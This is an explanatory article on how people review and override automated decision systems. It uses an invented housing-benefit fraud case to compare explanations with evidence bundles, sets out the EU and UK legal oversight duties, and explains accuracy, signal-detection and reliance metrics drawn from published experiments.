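# Explanations, evidence bundles and human overrides of automated decisions

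## Human review of automated decisions: overrides, explanations and evidence bundles

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system proposes a decision about a case and a person makes the final decision. Lenders use it for loan applications and employers for hiring, clinicians consult such systems on diagnoses, and some judges look at a computed risk score before they decide on bail. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the person may reject the system's proposal and is responsible for the final decision. The hope is that this person, often called the human in the loop, will catch the system's mistakes.

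The recommendation is the decision the system proposes. A reviewer adheres to it when the final decision matches it and overrides it when the final decision differs. These terms describe what the reviewer did, not why. In most workplaces, the reviewer sees the recommendation together with the case, so nobody records what she would have decided on her own. Her adherence may mean that she worked through the file and agreed, or that she clicked "approve" without reading it. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish this behaviour, which they call reliance, from trust, an attitude towards the system. A reviewer can distrust a system and still accept its output because she has many more cases to finish.

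Many organisations supplement the system's recommendation with an explanation of how it was reached or with documents from the case. This material may change how often reviewers override the recommendation, but the override rate alone does not show whether the final decisions are better.

### One case on three screens

An invented case illustrates the differences. A city's benefits office pays Ana, a tenant on a low income, a monthly housing benefit. Claimants must report any income. The office's system scans payments into claimants' bank accounts and finds three transfers of €450 to Ana, in March, April and May, all from the same private person. Ana reported none of them. The system recommends suspending her benefit for suspected fraud. A caseworker must approve the suspension or override the recommendation, in which case her benefit continues.

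The first screen shows the caseworker only Ana's name, a case number, the recommendation "suspend: suspected undeclared income" and two buttons. She can open the file in another program, but nothing prompts her to. If she doesn't, she can judge the recommendation only from her general experience of how often the system gets such cases wrong.

The second screen adds an explanation, which is a statement of why the system reached its recommendation. Here it is a short list of the inputs that counted most: equal transfers from one sender, no income report for the same months, and a change of address within the past year. Explanations can also take other forms, such as a heatmap showing which regions of an image influenced the output. A rationale is an explanation written in prose to justify the recommendation, now usually by a language model. In Ana's case, it might be a paragraph with this argument: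 equal monthly payments from a private individual are typical of informal wages, the claimant declared no wages, and suspension is therefore the appropriate step.

The third screen instead adds an evidence bundle, which is case material the reviewer can check for herself. It contains Ana's bank statements from January to May, with the three transfers marked, and the text of the rule, under which wages and regular gifts count as income but loan repayments do not. The statements also include evidence against the recommendation. In January, Ana sent €1,350 to the same person who later sent her the three payments of €450, which add up to exactly that amount. On this record, Ana lent someone money and got it back, so the recommendation is wrong and the caseworker should override it.

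If the January transfer had never happened, the same recommendation would probably be right. Yet the explanation on the second screen would be identical, because the system looks only at incoming payments and weighs the same three inputs in both versions of Ana's case. A caseworker cannot tell the two versions apart from the explanation alone, but can do so in a minute or two with the bank statements.

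An explanation is a claim about the system, and the caseworker can't test it properly without access to the system's workings, which she doesn't have. It may be false, if the listed inputs did not drive the recommendation. It may also be true and still accompany a wrong recommendation, as in Ana's case, where the system used the listed inputs but not the one that mattered. Evidence is material about the case. What the bank statement shows doesn't depend on how good the system is, and the caseworker can compare it with the bank's own records without trusting the system.

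In practice, the boundary between a rationale and an evidence bundle is less clear, because a rationale usually contains claims about the case as well as about the system's reasons. A caseworker can verify "three equal payments from one sender", for example, by opening the bank statements. An evidence bundle can also be incomplete, because a person or program chose what went in. If the bundle had left out the January statement, every line of it would still have been accurate, and the caseworker would still have suspended Ana's benefit. She can check what is in the bundle without trusting the system, but she can't check in the same way that nothing is missing. The third screen therefore includes the material against the recommendation as well as the material for it.

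### Why organisations want few overrides and regulators want them possible

Schoeffer and colleagues list cost-cutting, better decisions, and more robust and objective decisions among the motives for adopting these systems. Each motive gives the benefits office a reason to prefer few overrides. A caseworker can approve a recommendation with a click, but overriding it requires a written justification and perhaps a phone call to the claimant. If an approval takes five minutes and an override forty, an office that reviews 1,000 recommendations a month saves about 58 hours of work a month when caseworkers override 10% of them instead of 20%. Disputed cases also stay open longer, and if a claimant is hiding income, the office goes on paying in the meantime. Overrides can also make decisions less consistent, because two caseworkers with the same file may reach different decisions. An office that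 bought a system partly to end such differences will not want overrides to bring them back.

These are real advantages, but none of them depends on the decisions being right. The office saves its 58 hours even if all hundred missing overrides would have corrected mistakes and the claimants are left with the wrong decisions.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, part of its guidance on EU AI law, notes that systems which help decide on benefits may significantly affect a person's livelihood and fundamental rights. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes a list of twelve myths, which the law firm Fox Rothschild summarised in *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025). One myth is that systems reliably hand control to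 a person when a situation is unusual. Most systems are poor at detecting cases they can't handle. Nothing on the first screen marks Ana's case as unusual, for example. Another myth is that automation does not affect human judgment.

So reviewers need more than an override button. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a companion summary of the same report, they need the authority to act independently without fear of repercussions, and access to all the information necessary to evaluate the system's decisions. Marking caseworkers down for frequent overrides would seem to conflict with the first requirement, and showing them only the first screen would seem to conflict with the second. A later EDPS checklist (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight when processing poses a high risk to people's rights, while lighter arrangements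 may be enough elsewhere.

### The legal duty of human oversight

In the European Union, the duty comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article defines as the possible tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on a system's output, especially when the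 system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for systems that fall under the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

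The system in Ana's case would count as high-risk even though a person takes the final decision. One example on the European Commission's page is a system that screens benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes the flagged ones to a human case handler. The Commission treats it as high-risk because the flag itself can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It is more lenient towards tools that only present facts to the case handler. A program that summarises medical reports, for instance, can qualify for an exception, provided that the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This distinction is close to the one between recommendation and evidence. But adding an evidence bundle would not take the benefits office's system out of the high-risk class, since the system would still be recommending a suspension. These details may change, as the Commission's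 formal guidelines on classification were still a draft open for consultation when the law firm McCann FitzGerald summarised them in its *Essential Services Spotlight*.

Article 14 covers what the overseer is able to do. It sets no override rate and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and a caseworker may be fully aware of automation bias and still approve Ana's suspension. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies as an open problem the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective and for when overseers recognise automation bias in themselves.

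British law has a similar effect through a different rule. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law, treats a decision as based solely on automated processing when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and special rules then apply. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, rules out token gestures and rubber-stamping as meaningful involvement. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of the updated guidance, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. A British benefits office therefore has its own legal reason to show that its caseworkers meaningfully review automated outputs.

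### Three claims in a chain

An office that attaches explanations or evidence in the hope of getting both fewer overrides and better decisions is relying on three claims, one after the other:

1. The material raises the reviewer's confidence that her final decision is right.
2. Reviewers who are more confident override less.
3. When reviewers override less, more of the final decisions are right.

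It is easy to run these together, since each sounds plausible. Each can fail while the others hold.

The caseworker who was about to approve the suspension finds the January transfer on the third screen and becomes less sure. The evidence bundle has worked as it should. Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy. In experiments reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations made people more confident about visual puzzles but no more accurate. On questions from the US law school admission test, however, rationales from a language model did raise accuracy.

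The second claim depends on what the reviewer is confident about. Two caseworkers could both report high confidence, yet one would approve because they are certain that the payments are wages, while the other would override because they are certain that the payments are a repaid loan. In the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that participants who were surer of their own answer before they saw the AI's were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer. This is weak evidence because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 27 people, but it runs against the assumption that more confidence means fewer overrides. Schoeffer and colleagues point to time constraints and perceived risk as other influences on whether people follow a recommendation. An explanation could also reduce overrides simply because it gives a hurried caseworker something to paste into the justification field.

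The third depends on which overrides disappear. If a fluent rationale leads the caseworker to approve a suspension she would otherwise have rejected, the override rate falls and Ana loses money she was entitled to. In the version of the case without the January transfer, the same rationale would prevent a mistake if it stopped a caseworker from overriding on a hunch that Ana seemed honest. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations that improve accuracy by the same amount, although one increases overrides and the other reduces them.

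The material can therefore be worth having even if the chain breaks. A good evidence bundle might lower confidence, increase overrides and improve decisions, although an office counting on the 58 hours would be disappointed. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. A survey in which caseworkers report that explanations make them surer is evidence only for the first claim. From logs of approvals and overrides, the office can learn that overrides fell after it introduced the second screen, but not whether confidence had anything to do with it. To test the third claim, someone has to work out the right decision for each case without seeing what the system recommended.

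## What an override rate says about decision quality

Suppose the benefits office does that work for a month of reviews. Each case now has a reference answer, the decision that the office treats as right when it scores the review. Every review then falls into one of four groups, and Schoeffer and colleagues build their framework on them:

| | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
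| Reviewer accepts it | Correct adherence | Missed error |
| Reviewer overrides it | Wrong override | Correct override |

Write each group as a share of all reviews. The left-hand column adds up to the accuracy of the system on its own. The final decisions are right in the top left and bottom right cells:

AI accuracy = correct adherence + wrong overrides

Final accuracy = correct adherence + correct overrides

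The second line holds only when there are two possible decisions. Ana's benefit either stops or continues, so a caseworker who rejects the wrong option is left with the right one. If the caseworker could also reduce the benefit, she might override a wrong suspension and still get the case wrong.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the effect of having a reviewer at all:

Final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

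The override rate is the sum of those two quantities, so an office that logs only how often its caseworkers override can't calculate the difference between them, which is the figure it needs.

### How far accuracy can vary at one override rate

Schoeffer and colleagues use an example of ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, to show that the same override rate can produce different decision quality. The reviewer accepts seven and overrides three, so AI accuracy and adherence are both 70%. If she overrides the three wrong recommendations, every final decision is right. Each time she overrides a right recommendation instead, she adds two wrong decisions, because she changes a right answer and accepts a wrong one. Final accuracy is therefore 100% with no mistaken overrides, 80% with one, 60% with two and 40% with three.

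The reviewer overrides 30% of recommendations in all four versions, which equals the system's error rate, so an office gains little by setting the error rate as a target for overrides. The range of possible final accuracy narrows when reviewers rarely override. If a system is 90% accurate, final accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100% with a 10% override rate, and from 88% to 92% with a 2% rate.

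A system's accuracy also limits how many overrides can be correct. If a system is 90% accurate, correct overrides can make up at most 10% of all reviews. A reviewer who overrides 20% or more of the decisions must therefore make at least as many wrong overrides as correct ones, so she cannot be more accurate than the system.

What about a reviewer who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones? She overrides both kinds at the same rate. Call that rate *o* and the AI accuracy *p*. Her correct overrides come to *o*(1 − *p*) of all reviews and her wrong overrides to *op*, so her effect on accuracy is

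*o*(1 − *p*) − *op* = *o*(1 − 2*p*)

If a reviewer overrides yes-or-no decisions at random, any override rate above zero lowers expected accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. With 70% AI accuracy and a 30% override rate, expected accuracy falls by 12 percentage points to 58%. The reviewer's best policy is never to override, which only matches the system's accuracy.

The proof is about averages, so a reviewer may still beat the AI by luck in a small batch. In the ten-case example, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who picks her three overrides at random has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI. The chance is about 31% if she reviews 100 cases and accepts 95% of the recommendations from a system that is 60% accurate. If caseworkers do slightly better than the system for a month, that is therefore weak evidence that they can spot its mistakes.

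The same formula implies that if reviewers cannot tell right advice from wrong, anything that makes them more compliant will raise final accuracy. An explanation could do this without helping anyone understand a single case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the experiment found no difference between the explanations' effects on adherence to right and wrong advice. The paper warns against treating the gain as an improvement in telling right advice from wrong.

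### Two bundles that both lower the override rate

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 recommended suspensions are wrong. The office compares two evidence bundles with its existing screen, using the same mix of cases for each.

| | Baseline | Bundle A | Bundle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| Correct overrides | 60 | 30 | 75 |
| Wrong overrides | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 70 | 25 |
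| Correct adherence | 840 | 870 | 885 |
| Override rate | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 90% | 96% |

Both bundles lower the override rate, A more than B, but only B improves the decisions. Bundle A might be a packet that leaves out evidence like the January transfer. It prevents 30 wrong overrides but causes 30 more missed errors, so accuracy stays at 90%, the same as the system would achieve without human review.

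A common kind of audit, which examines only the overridden cases, would not catch this. The office's auditors would find half the overrides justified at baseline and half under Bundle A. The extra missed errors are all among the accepted recommendations, so the auditors also have to check a sample of those.

Schoeffer and colleagues call adherence "over-reliance" when it exceeds the system's accuracy and "under-reliance" when it falls below it. By that definition the baseline caseworkers under-rely, since they accept 88% of the recommendations of a system that is right 90% of the time. Yet they still accept 40 wrong recommendations. The definition considers only overall adherence, and a group of reviewers can accept too much in some cases while overriding too much in others.

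To score how well reviewers choose their overrides, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a number called Q, the quality of reliance. It places the final accuracy within the range that is possible at the observed level of adherence:

Q = (final accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

At baseline, 88% adherence allows any accuracy from 78% to 98%. The actual accuracy of 90% is 12 points above the bottom of that 20-point range, so Q is 0.60. The range is 84% to 96% for Bundle A, where Q is 0.50, and 81% to 99% for Bundle B, where Q is 0.83. In all three columns, Q also equals the number of correct overrides divided by the most that could have been correct: 60 out of 100 at baseline, 30 out of 60 under A and 75 out of 90 under B. The harm in Bundle A is therefore visible in Q but not in accuracy, which is 90% both at baseline and under A.

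Schoeffer and colleagues' formula for Q includes AI accuracy, although they describe Q as unaffected by it and therefore suitable for comparing studies that used different systems. With 88% adherence and 90% final accuracy, Q is 0.60 if the system is 90% accurate but 0.92 if it is 80% accurate. A Q of 0.5 is well above chance. A caseworker who overrode at random would be expected to score 0.12 at the baseline override rate and 0.10 at either of the others, so even Bundle A's reviewers did far better than random overriding.

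Real reviewers sometimes do worse than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. Schoeffer and colleagues apply the framework to an experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in which the AI was about 67% accurate. Participants who saw static explanations accepted 86% of its recommendations and were 61.5% accurate, worse than the AI alone. Correct overrides made up 4.1% of their decisions and wrong overrides 10.0%, so Q, the share of overrides that were correct, was 0.29. Random overriding would have produced a Q of about 0.33. With interactive explanations, Q was 0.22.

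### When one mistake costs more than the other

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. In this example a missed error takes away a benefit that someone like Ana is entitled to, and she may then be unable to pay her rent. A wrong override lets a payment continue that should have stopped, and the office may recover it later. Suppose the office decides that a missed error is five times as bad, and counts each wrong override as one unit of loss:

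- Baseline: 40 × 5 + 60 = 260
- Bundle A: 70 × 5 + 30 = 380
- Bundle B: 25 × 5 + 15 = 140

If caseworkers approved everything, the loss would be 500. The baseline caseworkers don't improve accuracy, but they cut that loss almost in half by replacing 60 high-loss mistakes with 60 low-loss ones.

The factor of five is a judgement, and people will dispute it. Bundle B is better than the baseline at any positive weights because it reduces both kinds of mistake. Bundle A is worse than the baseline if a missed error is even slightly more harmful than a wrong override, and better if it is less harmful. The office would also need separate tallies if its system recommended continuing some benefits as well as suspending others, because a missed error would then sometimes be an undetected fraud, with a different harm and a different victim.

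Bundle A saves more staff time, however. If approvals take five minutes and overrides take forty, Bundle A saves 35 hours compared with the baseline and Bundle B saves 17.5.

Schoeffer and colleagues handle unequal errors with the F-score, a measure from machine learning. It combines precision, here the share of accepted recommendations that were right, with recall, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer accepted:

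Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

When β is 1, the two kinds of mistake count equally, and Bundle A scores slightly higher than the baseline (0.946 against 0.944). When β is 0.5, a missed error counts four times as much as a wrong override, and Bundle A scores lower than the baseline (0.933 against 0.950). Bundle B scores highest at both settings. The scores are close because each column contains at least 840 correct adherences, which far outnumber the mistakes. A plain sum of losses is easier to read, and it lets the people who set the weights see what they have agreed to.

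### Separating skill from reluctance

Overrides can fall because reviewers have become better at recognising correct recommendations, or because they have become more reluctant to object to anything. Signal detection theory, a model of how people distinguish a signal from noise, measures these two changes separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to human oversight, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) does the same, and its preconditions for successful monitoring include that the overseer can detect the relevant cues (in Ana's case, the January transfer).

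In the model, every recommendation looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. She overrides a recommendation when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages.

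Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right recommendations that she overrides. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

At baseline, the caseworkers override 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations (H = 0.60) and 60 of the 900 right ones (F = 0.067). The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here z(H) is 0.25 and z(F) is −1.50. d′ is z(H) minus z(F), or 1.75, and c is half their sum with the sign reversed, or about 0.62.

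| | Baseline | Bundle A | Bundle B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 60% | 30% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.75 | 1.31 | 2.80 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

A higher criterion, c, means that caseworkers are less ready to override. Bundle B barely changes c but greatly raises sensitivity, so overrides fall mainly because the caseworkers stop objecting to right recommendations. Under Bundle A, they become much more reluctant to override and worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

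That loss of sensitivity is easy to overlook because accuracy held steady at 90%. If the caseworkers had only become more reluctant to override, accuracy would have risen. Under the model, 60 overrides at their earlier d′ of 1.75 would have included about 40 correct and 20 wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 92%. With Bundle A, they made 30 correct and 30 wrong overrides.

Even so, claimants would have been worse off with the caseworkers who were more reluctant to override but just as skilled. Those caseworkers would have missed 60 errors, and the weighted loss would have risen from 260 to 320 even though accuracy improved.

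This raises the question of how often they ought to override. For every wrong recommendation there are nine right ones. To maximise accuracy, a caseworker should override only when what she sees is at least nine times as likely under a wrong recommendation as under a right one. If a missed error costs five times as much as a wrong override, 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 times is enough. In the model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of that ratio divided by d′. With d′ at 1.75, it works out as follows:

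- For the highest accuracy, c should be about 1.25. Caseworkers then override about 5% of recommendations and reach 92% accuracy.
- For the lowest loss at five to one, c should be about 0.34. They then override about 17%, and the loss is about 248, although accuracy falls to 87%.

The baseline caseworkers' override rate of 12% is too high if the goal is accuracy, but too low if the goal is to protect claimants. An office has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is before it can set a sensible target for the override rate.

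These results depend on the assumption that the suspiciousness of correct and wrong recommendations follows two bell curves with the same spread. If some of the system's errors are glaring and others nearly invisible, wrong recommendations will vary more in how suspicious they look, and the calculated d′ will change with the reviewer's threshold even if the reviewer's ability does not. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative called A′, which isn't based on bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination.

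Pooling different reviewers' cases also distorts d′. If two caseworkers each have a d′ of 1.75, but one has a criterion of 0 and the other a criterion of 1.5, combining equal numbers of their cases gives a d′ of about 1.38. A drop like the one under Bundle A could therefore arise partly because some caseworkers had become far more reluctant to override than others. The office should calculate d′ separately for each caseworker who has enough cases.

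Wrong recommendations are rare, so a test often includes only a few. A caseworker who catches all ten errors in a test has a hit rate (H) of 100%, which makes z(H) infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit to the number of hits and one case to the total, and does the same for false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. But the correction makes the score depend on the length of the test. For someone who catches every error, the corrected z(H) is 1.69 after ten errors and 2.58 after a hundred.

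Comparing studies also requires checking how each defines a hit. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a hit as accepting correct advice and a false alarm as accepting incorrect advice. Applying these definitions to the table above would leave d′ unchanged and reverse the sign of c.

### Measures that start from the reviewer's own judgement

The measures so far credit a caseworker with correct adherence whether the system changed her mind or merely repeated what she already thought. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that this says little about how she dealt with the advice. In their set-up, a person first judges the case alone, then sees the recommendation, and then makes a final decision. They define two measures, both restricted to cases in which the first judgement and the advice disagree:

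- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the first judgement was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the first judgement was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the person sticks with her own answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer scores 1 on each. Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who always keeps their own answer scores the reverse, so the two measures belong together. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar past cases raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed influential features, but lowered relative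 self-reliance compared with no explanation. Either measure alone would have made the similar cases look only helpful or only harmful.

Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, found a larger split without changing the explanation. Their participants diagnosed fictitious patients with help from two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. With the dengue-heavy model, relative self-reliance was higher (0.75 against 0.58) and relative AI reliance was much lower (0.12 against 0.55). Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the model's bias and began ignoring its advice. That would explain the high self-reliance, but ignoring advice doesn't separate good advice from bad. With the dengue-heavy model, participants on average abandoned a correct first answer in 25% of the cases where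 the advice was wrong, and adopted correct advice in only 12% of the cases where their first answer was wrong.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and some saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 39% with this explanation and 30% without it. Relative self-reliance was 69% with it and 72% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants were not simply following the AI more often, since self-reliance would then have dropped significantly. However, self-reliance did drop by 2.4 points, so the experiment does not rule out a modest increase in plain compliance.

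*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the same as adherence, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found each fraction in eight, relative AI reliance in ten and relative self-reliance in nine. They point out that neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction distinguishes a switch to right advice from a switch to wrong advice.

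Most workplaces never record a first judgement, so they can't calculate any measure that depends on one. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore focus on reviews without one, and they add that people who commit to an answer first may be reluctant to change it. *Beyond AI advice* describes a way to estimate how often people accepted advice without recording their first judgements, by comparing their decisions with those of a control group who judged the same cases without advice. This method gives an estimate for each case, but it can't show what a particular reviewer would have decided without the advice.

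The larger gap is that Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person's first judgement already matches the AI's recommendation. If her final decision matches too, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she rejects the answer that both of them gave, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word for it. In a two-option task, leaving these cases out removes four of the eight possible combinations of first judgement, advice and final decision. Raees and Papangelis describe another scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, that classifies all eight by whether the outcome was beneficial or detrimental.

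The omitted cases may be the most important ones for evidence bundles. If Ana's caseworker first thinks "wages", she makes the same mistake as the system. If the January transfer then leads her to override the system, the bundle has prevented a wrongful suspension, but neither relative measure includes the case.

Relative self-reliance can miss an improvement in correct overrides, as the 1,000 cases show. Suppose the caseworkers now record a first judgement, and that it is right for 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations. They stick to that correct judgement in 36 of the 40 cases with or without Bundle B, so relative self-reliance is 0.90 either way. In the other 60 cases, a second look at the file leads them to override 24 times without the bundle and 39 times with it. Total correct overrides therefore rise from 60 to 75 with the bundle.

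## Experiments that add model explanations to a recommendation

Most experiments on explanations use a predictive model, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan, and show people how the model used its inputs. A feature-based explanation lists the inputs, as on the caseworker's second screen, often with a figure for how strongly each one pushed the recommendation one way or the other. SHAP is a common method for calculating these figures. For images, the explanation is usually a heatmap. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as a monthly income €200 higher. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases.

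To find out what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a recommendation and its explanation with people who see the same recommendation alone. Comparing them with unaided people mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that allows both comparisons. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap.

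Surgeons gained six percentage points with "AI with explanations" compared with unaided reading. The AI's prediction accounted for 5.2 of those points. The heatmap added the other 0.8, which was not a statistically significant difference. The three conditions came in sequence, so even the 0.8 points could reflect more time with the scan. When surgeons changed a decision in response to the explanation, the change was for the worse 31% of the time.

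### Experiments with non-specialists

Explanations had raised accuracy in experiments before 2020, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the unaided person and the best human-AI team. In such cases, an explanation can raise accuracy simply by discouraging people from overriding the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly notes that such gains may mean that people decided better, or only that the explanations convinced them to trust the AI blindly.

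Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, because an evenly matched person and AI can together outperform either one alone if the person accepts the right recommendations and rejects the wrong ones. Across three datasets, participants working with the AI did outperform both, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, so correct and wrong overrides both became rarer.

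Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) report enough detail in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* to separate the two kinds of override. They asked 121 people without lending expertise to accept or reject 12 loan applications, using six facts about each loan. The AI was right about eight applications and wrongly recommended two approvals and two rejections. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw how important each of the six facts was to the model in general. A third saw the predicted profit or loss from lending and from not lending. These predicted outcomes give a reason for the recommendation but don't show how the model weighed its inputs.

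In the table, the override rates for right recommendations in the first two rows follow from the accuracies that Jakubik and colleagues report.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 38.0% | 20.2% | 65.9% |
| With feature importance | 37.5% | 18.4% | 66.9% |
| With predicted outcomes | 29.1% | 16.2% | 65.5% |

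Showing people feature importance had very little effect. Showing them predicted outcomes reduced overrides by 9 points for wrong recommendations and 4 points for right ones. Final accuracy barely changed because there were twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the gain from overriding fewer right ones nearly offset the loss from overriding fewer wrong ones. With predicted outcomes, people became more reluctant to override (the criterion rose from 0.57 to 0.77) and, if anything, slightly worse at choosing when to do it (d′, a rough estimate from group averages, fell from 0.53 to 0.43).

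This was a pilot, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The rise in accepted wrong recommendations had a p-value of 0.14, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about one time in seven if predicted outcomes had no effect. A plausible cause of the rise is that people followed the AI more often when the screen showed a predicted loss from lending, in 80.6% of cases against 70.7% with the recommendation alone. The groups behaved similarly when the predicted figure was a profit. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this pattern from prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

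Another reason is that the model predicts an outcome for each option and recommends the option with the better prediction, so the predictions on the screen are always consistent with the recommendation. In the four cases where the recommendation was wrong, the predictions were also wrong, and a participant who used them to check the recommendation would have found no discrepancy.

An explanation can also make people override more. Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl (2024) used an AI that predicted from short biographies whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read the biographies and accepted or overrode the predictions. Some explanations highlighted words related to the task, such as "research" or "schools", while others highlighted gendered words, such as "he" or "she". Participants who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more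 likely to override, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* They suspected gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of participants who saw task-related words.

That comparison is between two explanations, so it doesn't measure what either adds to a recommendation alone. But it does separate judgements about the system from judgements about the case. A participant may fairly object that "she" is a bad reason for a model to guess that someone is a schoolteacher, but the woman in the biography may still be one. De-Arteaga concludes that the explanations made people's decisions neither better nor fairer.

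Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested four kinds of explanation. They divided 288 people, most with little experience of loan approval, equally among six groups. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on test data. Each of the other four groups saw all of this plus one kind of explanation: similar cases, feature contributions, a rule or counterfactuals. Each person practised on eight loan applications with feedback and then decided eight more without feedback.

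Cau and Spano predicted that feature-based explanations would produce the highest accuracy, but the data did not support this. In pairwise comparisons, accuracy did not differ significantly between any two of the six groups, including the group without AI. They nevertheless credit counterfactual explanations with better accuracy in their abstract. That claim rests on a result with a p-value of 0.015, which missed the 0.01 threshold they had set in advance, and on later exploratory analyses in which counterfactuals increased reliance when the AI was correct. This evidence justifies another experiment on counterfactuals, but does not yet justify showing them to caseworkers.

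The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant would agree with the AI by about 3.4. Someone who accepts 60% of low-confidence recommendations would therefore accept about 84% of high-confidence ones. The group without explanations also saw the confidence figure, so the experiment tested whether explanations helped people who already had some guidance about when to agree.

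### Do explanations make people abandon right answers?

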